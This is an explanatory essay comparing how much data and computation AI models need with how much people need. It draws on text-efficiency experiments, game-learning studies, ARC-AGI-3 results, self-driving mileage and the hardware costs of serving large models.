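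The idea fits the fact that people forget most of what they read but apply the rest flexibly, whereas a large model can memorise a page after seeing it once. Gwern calls the proposal speculative and doesn't report any test at that size. He also lists facts about brains that seem to count against it. Children who lose half of their brain early in life can develop surprisingly well, and brain volume has only a modest effect on intelligence. These facts would be a serious problem for the idea if every synapse mattered, but a network with far more capacity than its data requires could probably lose half of that capacity without much harm.

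It is also unclear how many weights are equivalent to one synapse. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues found that imitating a detailed simulation of a single nerve cell from the cortex took an artificial network of five to eight layers. If a cell is that complicated, counting each synapse as one weight could greatly underestimate the brain's size. Byrnes doubts that all this complexity is useful. He points out that engineers need a model with 22 parameters to fully describe a real transistor, although a transistor in a computer only has to switch on and off.

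### Reusing the same text

Kim and colleagues directly tested how much extra computation can help when text is scarce. They gave their models 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel estimates a person receives by adulthood, and set no limit on computation. With ordinary methods, a model's loss on new text began to rise after too many passes over the training text, because the model had memorised it. Larger networks had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

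Kim and colleagues solved this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step and so discourages memorising. For the largest networks, the best setting was more than 30 times the usual one. With this change and careful tuning, larger networks always did better, but the gains from size shrank quickly. They estimated that even an infinitely large network would reach a loss of 3.43, and the one with 1.4 billion weights was already within about 0.04 of that. The best ordinary model would need 2.09 times as much text to match the actual network, and 2.29 times as much to match the infinite one. On this evidence, brain-sized networks would gain very little from their size unless developers also trained them differently.

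Averaging the predictions of several networks, a method known as ensembling, worked better. The researchers trained the networks on the same text from different random starting weights. One theory is that ensembling helps because each network learns only some of the useful patterns in the data, and different networks learn different ones. An ensemble of five networks, each with 1.4 billion weights, did as well as an ordinary model trained on 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many networks of infinite size raised the factor to 5.17. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving in data would be about the same with much more text.

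Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every network has to process every request. The researchers therefore used an ensemble of eight networks to generate text, and trained one new network on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new network was an eighth of the ensemble's size but kept 83% of its improvement. This makes the method more attractive for a model that will have many copies, because the developer trains the ensemble once and every copy benefits without needing more computation to run.

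The saving in data was larger when Kim and colleagues started with a pretrained model, a version of Llama with 3 billion weights, and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using an ensemble, because the researchers had also improved other training settings. But it suggests that models with good prior knowledge can learn a new subject from much less text than developers normally use.

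### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The start-up Q Labs runs an open challenge called the NanoGPT Slowrun, in which entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on time or computation. The entry with the lowest loss on new text wins. Q Labs measures an entry's data efficiency by how much text a standard open-source model, nanochat, needs to reach the same loss. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency from an ensemble of networks with 18 billion weights in total.

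Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report in *q0* that the factor was 12.9 by June. Their method avoids training every member of the ensemble from scratch. Each network goes through many short cycles of two passes over the text. In each cycle, the training steps start large to push the network towards a new solution, then shrink so that it can settle. The software saves a copy at the end of each cycle, and from the ninth cycle on, the network also learns to match the previous copy's predictions. The software then uses a small amount of text that the networks haven't trained on to set how much each saved copy counts in the final average.

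The ensemble of five networks, trained with 960 passes over the text in total, matched nanochat trained on 1.29 billion tokens. Its average score on three tests of school science and everyday physics matched that of nanochat trained on 1.6 billion tokens, 16 times as many as the ensemble used. Those scores are noisy, and the factor varied from 13 to 20 between the tests.

A better network and routine repetition, rather than the new method, account for about a fourfold improvement. After one ordinary pass, the Slowrun network did as well as nanochat trained on about 230 million tokens, and after four passes it matched nanochat trained on 400 million. Going from 256 passes to 960 nearly quadrupled the training but raised the total improvement only from a factor of 12 to 12.9. Counting repeats, the ensemble processed 96 billion tokens, 75 times as many as the nanochat model it matched.

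All this training still took only about 1 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which a brain would perform in two to five weeks by Carlsmith's central estimate. So the experiments don't show what a model could learn from 100 million tokens with as much computation as a brain performs in childhood. But the small gain from the last 700 passes suggests that more passes of the same kind would not add much.

### Rewriting the text

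A developer can also use computation to produce new text from old. In 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues proposed a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It finds pairs of related documents in the training text and trains a model to write one document of each pair when given the other. That model then writes new documents based on the rest of the text, and the researchers add them to the training data. In tests on models with 3 billion and 6 billion weights, the method worked better than simply repeating the original text. It achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much original text.

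The new documents contain no facts that weren't in the originals. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), they help because they make connections between documents explicit. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how the words within each document fit together, but doesn't directly teach it what two accounts of the same event have in common. The method isn't entirely self-contained, because its search for related documents relied on a separate, previously trained model.

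Outside help is a bigger concern in a later experiment, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), which used a version of Llama with 8 billion weights to rewrite each document up to 32 times. Training on both the originals and the rewrites worked as well as having 1.48 times as much original text. The factor rose to 1.80 when Llama inserted explanations throughout each document, showing how the later part followed from the earlier part. The researchers expect the method to work without a stronger model, but Llama had itself learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so the new model indirectly drew on far more text than its own 200 million tokens.

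Rewriting text also takes more computing time than repeating it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that, for the same number of training tokens, its method of producing synthetic text takes 5 times as much computing time as simple repetition for a model with 400 million weights, and 2.6 times as much for one with 1.1 billion.

### How much of the gap these methods close

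The factors in the table come from different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Original text | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (2025), five networks | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times |
| Kim and colleagues (2025), extrapolated to the limit | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times |
| Kim and colleagues (2026), rewriting by Llama | 200 million tokens | 1.48 to 1.80 times |
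| Q Labs, March 2026 | 100 million tokens | 10 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, June 2026 | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times |

Open-weight models receive roughly 56,000 to 150,000 times as much language as Patel's young adult. Dividing these ratios by 12.9 leaves a gap of roughly 4,000 to 12,000 times.

A more generous calculation combines the fivefold reduction in data from ensembles with the reduction from an infinitely large network. This probably counts some of the reduction twice, since the fivefold figure already assumes infinitely large networks. Even so, matching the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 would take about 17 billion and 260 billion tokens, or 67 and 1,000 times what a young adult receives. Part of this gap reflects the models' much broader knowledge, but even with the known ways of replacing text with computation, current models would still need more text than a person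 receives.

The experiments support the claim that developers have neglected data efficiency. Q Labs reached a tenfold gain in data efficiency within weeks of starting its challenge, and strong weight decay and ensembles are old ideas. All of these experiments used small models and little text, so it is uncertain whether the gains would carry over to a frontier training run.

### Whether a better algorithm would save both

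Byrnes thinks the tradeoff between data and computation comes from current methods, and that the brain uses an undiscovered algorithm that would need less of both. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train human-level AI, mainly because of his ideas about what the brain computes. He treats the brain's data efficiency as secondary evidence.

Byrnes also questions whether we can learn much about people from repeated passes over the same data. Someone who replays a chess game in their head, or relives an embarrassing moment from school, is paying little attention to their surroundings. Human replay therefore takes time away from new experience, and nobody could go through their whole life 960 times. Replay could still matter if the brain rehearsed events unconsciously and much faster than they happened, but he finds that implausible.

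Byrnes accepts that the brain-size story is consistent but thinks it leaves out how different brains are from language models. Brains keep learning throughout life, for example, and the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

Byrnes's critics reply that most known ways of saving data use more computation. Examples include ensembles, repeated passes, rewritten documents and the imagined practice that helps some game-playing programs learn. If human-like learning combines methods of this kind, it will probably need large data centres. The pattern is reasonable evidence about the methods researchers have tried, but a contest with unlimited computation naturally attracts methods that use a lot of it. There are also exceptions. In 2026 Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of wordless patterns produced by simple random rules.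 When they then trained it on ordinary text, it learned about 1.5 times as fast and reached a slightly better final result. This method reduces both data and computation, though the saving is tiny compared with what Byrnes expects.

Gwern gives other reasons to doubt that biology has a special design. Different kinds of artificial network improve with scale at similar rates, which suggests that changing the architecture helps less than one might hope. The human brain also looks much like an enlarged primate brain, with few obvious new parts. This counts against a uniquely human algorithm, but other mammals might have the same good algorithm in smaller brains.

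Much of the dispute depends on how much computation a brain performs. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 chip computes only as fast as a brain, so it would need 20 years to do a childhood's computation. It would need about ten weeks at the low end of his range and 2,000 years at the high end. Byrnes's guess is plausible near the low end, or if most of the brain's activity is unnecessary for intelligence.

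People who agree that something is missing can still disagree about what to expect. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that human-level AI is far away because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes worries that somebody may find the missing algorithm and run it on cheap hardware. Governments could then do little to control such systems by restricting access to large numbers of chips.

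### Companies working on data efficiency

Investors have begun to put large sums into the search for better methods. In October 2026 the San Francisco company Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The company, founded in late 2025, is trying to train AI with less data and less computation, and has no product yet. Its co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to grow faster than the supply of either chips or data. In May, Flourish, which wants to build brain-inspired AI that uses less energy, was reportedly trying to raise about $500 million.

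The size of these investments shows how valuable data-efficient training would be, but is weak evidence that it is achievable. Flapping Airplanes is also rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Spector says getting even 10% more out of each chip would be extremely valuable, so the company could succeed commercially without reducing the data its models need.

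## Tests of people and machines on the same new task

A child and a language model are hard to compare because they learn from different inputs and end up with different skills. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar task and counting how much practice each needs. They have mostly used video games, because software can record every key press and a designer can change how a game looks without changing its rules.

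DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then from 13,300 years of play against versions of itself. A person can become competitive in under a year. But a new player already knows what soldiers and walls are for, while AlphaStar's network started from random numbers.

### Games with the familiar cues removed

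Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this kind of knowledge helps players. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. They then redrew the game in versions that gave players fewer clues. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and told them only to finish as fast as they could using the arrow keys.

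| Change to the game's appearance | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textured background hides the platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
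| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version people moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. Very general assumptions helped players most. Knowing that keys open doors saved them some time, but being able to tell which things stood out from the background and were worth visiting saved them more.

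The researchers also tested a learning program with a built-in reward for novelty. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, and the program took about 4 million. When the small game was redrawn without meaningful pictures, people needed 6,500 actions and the program needed about as many as before. Familiar pictures thus explained a factor of two in a gap of more than a thousandfold. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold on the small game, as it did on the large one, they would still need about 120 times fewer actions than the program. Part of that remaining gap comes from prior knowledge rather than a better way of learning, since the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves you left. The program was also a 2017 design, and newer ones need much less practice.

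Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, went straight to the princess and ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### A program with human-like assumptions

If people learn games quickly because of what they already assume, a program with similar assumptions should also learn quickly. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), using 90 simple games with 20 people playing each. Every object was a plain coloured block, so players couldn't tell what it did from its appearance, but they still usually finished within 1,000 actions.

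Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game contains kinds of objects, that some of them move by themselves or chase others, and that things happen when objects touch. It compares many possible sets of rules and gives the highest probability to those that best predict what it has seen. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. It then uses the most probable rules as a simulator to try out sequences of moves before making a move.

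The researchers scored efficiency by multiplying the share of levels a player completed by the number completed per action. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on about two thirds of them. DDQN, a standard deep-learning player, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. It was still pressing keys at random when most people had finished.

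EMPA's success supports the view that unequal priors explain much of the gap, at least in games, because it needed only old statistical methods and good assumptions. But the researchers chose assumptions that suited the test very well. EMPA describes possible rules in a simplified version of the language in which the games were written, and it receives a list of the objects and their positions, whereas a person has to work from the screen. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. People manage in such environments every day, but nobody has written down the assumptions they use there.

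### Practising inside a learned model of the world

Another way to save real practice is for a program to learn its own simulator, usually called a world model. In DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2023, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The program plays the real game for a while and stores what happened.
2. One network learns to compress each moment into a short list of numbers, and to predict the next list and any reward from the action taken.
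3. Starting from stored moments, the program plays out imagined sequences using only those predictions. A second network chooses the actions, and a third estimates how well things are going.
4. The program returns to the real game with its improved play, and the new experience corrects the simulator.

One real hour can thus supply many hours of practice if the predictions are good. DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. Finding them takes thousands of steps, with few rewards along the way. Its 2025 successor, Dreamer 4, found diamonds without playing the real game during training. It learned a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised inside it. Earlier programs that learned from recordings had used 100 times as much recorded play and did worse. Dreamer 4 also needed the players' key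 presses for only 100 of those hours to learn most of what each action does, so most of the data could be plain video.

EfficientZero V2, from 2024, has the best-known result in comparisons with people. It played each of 26 Atari games for 100,000 actions, or about two hours. It predicts the consequences of several possible moves before choosing one, and later reanalyzes its old games with its improved network to learn more from them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43.

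A few games with very high scores raise the mean a lot. EfficientZero V2 scored about 62,000 on Asterix, compared with a human score of 8,500, but only 100 on Private Eye, where the human score is about 70,000. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. It did best on fast games that award points constantly, and failed at ones where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Private Eye is a detective game, and a person who recognizes the detective already has some idea of what to look for.

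Whether imagined practice counts as data depends on why one is counting. A robotics company with few robots cares only about real experience, but Byrnes counts imagined practice too when he compares machines with people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, trained on about 40 million games against itself, far more than any person plays out in imagination. Byrnes would still consider that number important if later work showed that nearly all of the games could have taken place "in its head".

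### Puzzles scored by the number of moves

The programs above were all built to learn games. François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation has made a series of tests of whether the language models people use can learn an unfamiliar game without further training. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *AI's Achilles Heel*, a Scientific American interview from the time of ARC-AGI-2, the foundation reported that the average person scored 66%, and described the human way of learning as "orders of magnitude better" than AI's. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

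The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that replaced the earlier grid puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the later levels combine ideas from the earlier ones. Most of the games are private so that developers can't train on them.

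The score measures learning by counting actions on first contact. For each completed level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

so a model that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. In the official tests of expensive models, a run ends when the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that would have needed six times as many therefore gets the same zero as one that would never have finished, which makes very low scores a poor guide to how large the gap is.

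The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games may also suggest a more demanding human standard than the one it used. A game qualified if at least two of about ten members of the public finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. For each level, the scoring formula uses the median number of actions among people who completed it, which leaves out those who got stuck. The median replaced the second-best player's count in April 2026, raising scores by only about half a percentage point.

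### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 1%. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, which became 0.5% in the foundation's revised figures. A model could get 0.5% by finishing just one level at human speed, the first of five in one of 13 games.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from that spring to find where the models went wrong. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out what it was for. They also mistook the games for ones they had read about, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves acting on that mistake, much as Dubey's players had rushed to the princess. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did. It carried the misunderstanding into the second level and never recovered.

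Part of the trouble was in the test software. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only the moves and some brief notes, and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair. It has since begun to report results both with and without such settings.

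| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The July scores and the higher November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

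*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in The Next Web, stresses that the same weights produced both of GPT-6 Astra's scores. The higher score seems more relevant for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard setup is better for comparing models with each other, and even with that setup the best score rose from 0.5% to 79%.

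The number of moves fell as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the setup that keeps reasoning, the model used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. Instead, frontier models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. While playing, Astra built a kind of world model by keeping short notes, in its own algebra-like shorthand, on where things were and what each control did.

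The score counts actions but not thinking, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they solved. As in the experiments with small text corpora, the machine seems to need less experience partly because it uses more computation.

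### Is a prompt a fair match for an adult's learning?

An adult starting one of these games has decades of experience, but none with that game. A pretrained model that learns the game from its prompt is in much the same position. Comparing these two seems a much fairer way to measure how much new experience a learner needs than comparing a teenager with a randomly initialized network. The best models of late 2026 have caught up with people on this measure, at least in short puzzle games, so it's hard to argue that current AI can't learn new things quickly.

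People who think something basic is missing have good answers, though. One is that the comparison leaves out pretraining, and models seem to need far more text than any person reads before they can learn from prompts. The quick learning is still real, but the inefficiency occurs earlier, during pretraining.

The models may also have practised on similar games. A developer can generate millions of them for training, which makes the private games less new to the model. The foundation suspects that this happened with earlier versions of its test, perhaps by accident. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which reduces the benefit of such training but doesn't eliminate it. Better general reasoning or training on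 similar games could explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 95% within about ten weeks.

Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, found the result impressive and was delighted that the model builds symbolic world models (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He questions how robust the ability is and expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize agrees that its games are narrow. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the designers intended people to be able to finish each one within about 20 minutes.

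That time limit may matter most, because a new employee improves for months and remembers earlier mistakes, while a model keeps only what fits into its prompt or its notes. ARC-AGI-3 provides good evidence about the first 20 minutes with something new, but very little about the first year in a job, which is closer to what Patel has in mind.

### Adding a skill after pretraining

Patel's argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is meant to answer the objection about priors. If pretraining were a fair substitute for evolution and childhood, a pretrained model should need about as little training to learn its next skill as an educated adult does. Patel compares using hundreds of experts to teach a model each new skill to giving one person a couple of decades of courses and millions of exercises to learn to polish a Word file. The companies that supply this expert work earn billions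 of dollars a year.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes the same piecemeal process from the supplier's side. The start-up Mechanize builds environments in which models practise tasks and are graded automatically. Mechanize says that one engineer spends a week making each environment, which addresses a single failure seen in a frontier model. Reed thinks that models become good at what they practise, and that if practice in one area carried over widely to others, AI companies would have shown it by now.

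The companies' spending may reflect what they find profitable rather than what a model needs. They want a product that works reliably for millions of customers with different habits, and hundreds of experts supply that variety. A human accountant also relies on hundreds of experts, most of whom wrote textbooks and rules long before the accountant was born. Kim and colleagues' experiment with mathematical text suggests that developers use more material than they need.

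Models make a huge number of attempts per problem partly because a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information. A thousand graded attempts therefore carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 250 tokens of text. A student may receive more than that from half a page of comments on one failed attempt, so some of the gap between students and models comes from how little feedback models get in training. But students also learn from failures that nobody comments on, because they can often see for themselves where they went wrong, and current reward training makes little use of this kind of learning.

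Patel's example of a new programming language is less convincing, because a model that reads the documentation for an unfamiliar software library can often use the library correctly straight away. To make such a skill last, the developer has to train the model further, and this training involves the hundreds of experts. In people, quick learning and lasting learning are less sharply separated.

Reed also objects that better sample efficiency wouldn't help with most work, because the data doesn't exist. There is plenty of text about raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group, but very little that records, step by step, how someone did it. Programming is unusual because the text is the work itself. In his example, Claude can write compelling strategy advice for the board game Dominion, but its training rewarded advice that sounds good, and that doesn't necessarily produce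 winning play.

This is a strong point about models that stop learning when the developer releases them, but it is weaker against sample efficiency in general. New negotiators don't have a record of ten thousand negotiations either, but they can learn enough from taking part in a few. A model that learned as much from each attempt could collect its own data on the job. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a model inside a data centre, since they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on.

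### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of the gap. A teenager learns to drive in 20 to 30 hours, or 600 to 900 miles at 30 miles an hour. By 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. The table shows these distances in hours at the same speed, assuming a 16-year-old has lived 88,000 waking hours.

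| | Hours of driving | Compared with the lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 220,000 to 330,000 times more | 76 times more |
| Tesla | 330 million | 11 to 17 million times more | 3,800 times more |

Patel says that even if all 16 years of a teenager's life count as training, the self-driving companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. That ratio fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Counting the teenager's earlier life makes the gap much smaller, and this favors the machines because very little of childhood involves traffic.

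Mileage is also a poor measure of what the software needed to learn. Waymo's cars drive most of their miles to provide paid rides. A company that wants to remove the driver also has to show that its cars are safe. American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles, so measuring whether a car does better takes hundreds of millions of miles, however quickly the software learned. Teenagers don't have to provide similar proof, and newly licensed ones are fairly dangerous drivers.

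Some people attribute much of the remaining gap to the car's computer, which in a recent Tesla can hold only about 32 billion weights. The scaling formula for text gives a rough idea of how much extra data such a small network might need. Under the formula's 2024 refit, an infinitely large network would need only about 1/57 as much text to match a 32-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If driving followed the same formula, which nobody has established, network size could account for most of Waymo's 76-fold gap in the table but only a small part of Tesla's.

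But the car's computer limits only the size of the network that runs in the car. If a very large network could learn to drive from a few dozen hours on the road, a company could train one in a data centre and use it to teach the small one through demonstrations and simulated traffic. The small network might need an immense amount of practice, but hardly any of it would have to be on real roads. Waymo and Tesla already use large learned simulators in this way, and they have still collected data on a scale no human driver could match. The car's computer may limit how well the finished system drives, but it is a much less convincing explanation for why the system needs so many real miles.

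One defender of the explanation gives a 60% chance that a much larger model related to EfficientZero V2, with over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even at eight hours a day, two years of driving is about 200 to 300 times as long as a teenager's lessons, although the model would start without the experience a teenager has from childhood.

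Robot arms allow a useful comparison because people and AI systems can control the same machine, and an arm bolted to a factory floor can use a computer of any size. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours. The machinery is therefore good enough for a lot of useful work under human control. AI systems still can't use it for complex, open-ended tasks, even after developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations.

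## What it costs to copy and run a trained model

Once a model has learned a job, every copy of it can do that job, however much practice the learning took. Published figures make it possible to estimate what each copy costs to make and run.

### The size of the file

A model's file size is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight, then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits for everyday use, with little loss of quality. A trillion weights take up 1 terabyte (TB) at 8 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second transfers it in about 13 minutes. Storing a terabyte on a hard disk costs tens of dollars.

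The largest open-weight models are bigger than this. The download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion weights. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number, and its files take up about 1.56 TB, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. At exactly 4 bits per weight, they would take up 1.4 TB. About half of the difference comes from the number format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. Developers also usually keep some sensitive parts of a network at higher precision, which may account for the rest.

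K3 takes 21 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, and about a day and a half over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. If storing and sending each copy costs $100, 5,000 copies cost less than raising and schooling one American child.

### Why an instance needs so much fast memory

To produce each token, a chip multiplies its current input by the model's weights, so it has to move those weights from memory to its arithmetic units every time. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts, called experts, of which only a few are used for any one token. It uses 104 billion weights per token, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A solid-state drive that reads 10 gigabytes per second would need about five seconds to supply them, so a 500-token answer would take more than 40 minutes. Because different tokens use different experts, all 2.8 trillion weights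 have to be quickly accessible.

AI chips therefore come with their own high-bandwidth memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640. Holding K3's weights alone takes 20 H100s, even at 4 bits per weight. In a discussion on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open weights, one user seemed to expect K3 to fit into 640 gigabytes once it was compressed to 4 bits, and another explained that the weights were already that size.

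Newer hardware makes this easier. Nvidia sells racks of 72 connected GB200 chips, which together have 13.4 TB of fast memory and can read 576 TB per second. One rack could hold eight copies of K3's weights, but providers prefer to use most of the memory for users' conversations.

### How one instance serves many people

Fetching half a terabyte of weights to write one token for one person would be very wasteful, so a rack batches requests. It fetches the weights once and writes the next token of hundreds of answers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the timing for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, on one GB200 rack. Each user sends 8,000 tokens, perhaps a long document with a question about it, and gets 1,000 back.

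- **Arithmetic:** The rack can process all the tokens a user sends at once, but has to write the answer one token at a time. The two stages take about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per user.
- **Fetching the weights:** Fetching 500 gigabytes takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the rack does it for every token it writes. For 1,000 tokens this comes to 869 milliseconds, however many users share the batch.
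- **Fetching each user's notes:** The rack stores intermediate results from each conversation, known as the KV cache, so that it needn't process the earlier text again. Fetching them takes 0.5 milliseconds per user.

Chips can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so a batch of *B* users takes 1.5 × *B* milliseconds or 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds, whichever is longer.

| Users in the batch | Time to finish | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
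|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 0.87 seconds | 11,400 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 330 |

With 869 users, the rack generates 580 times as much text as with one, and each user waits only 50% longer. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding users only slows everyone down. The formula overestimates the time for very small batches, because a single user's token needs only some of the experts, but it is about right for large ones.

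Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 measured runs of a closely related model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated speed in arithmetic and 30% in moving data, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Providers can recover some of the lost speed by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one step. With these effects included, Epoch AI estimates that one rack can generate about 400,000 tokens per second.

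Batching lets one instance of a model, meaning one set of weights running on one rack, hold thousands of conversations at once, which makes it easy to miscount AI workers. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex. By that definition, a thousand agents may need only one instance.

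### What an hour of agent work costs

Agents are harder to serve than people who ask short questions. A programming agent may have 128,000 tokens of code and earlier steps in its prompt. On K2.6, the notes for a session that long take up about 4.5 gigabytes, and relating each new token to all the earlier ones takes more arithmetic as the session gets longer.

The table shows how much difference this makes. Its figures are Epoch AI's estimates for all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, divided by the number of racks, about 48,000. Each session gets 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users will accept. The last column assumes a provider pays $300 an hour for a rack, or about $4 per chip.

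| Tokens in the prompt | Tokens written per second, one rack | Sessions at once, one rack | Hardware cost per session-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 417,000 | 11,900 | 2.5 cents |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 3,600 | 8 cents |
| 128,000 | 10,400 | 300 | $1 |

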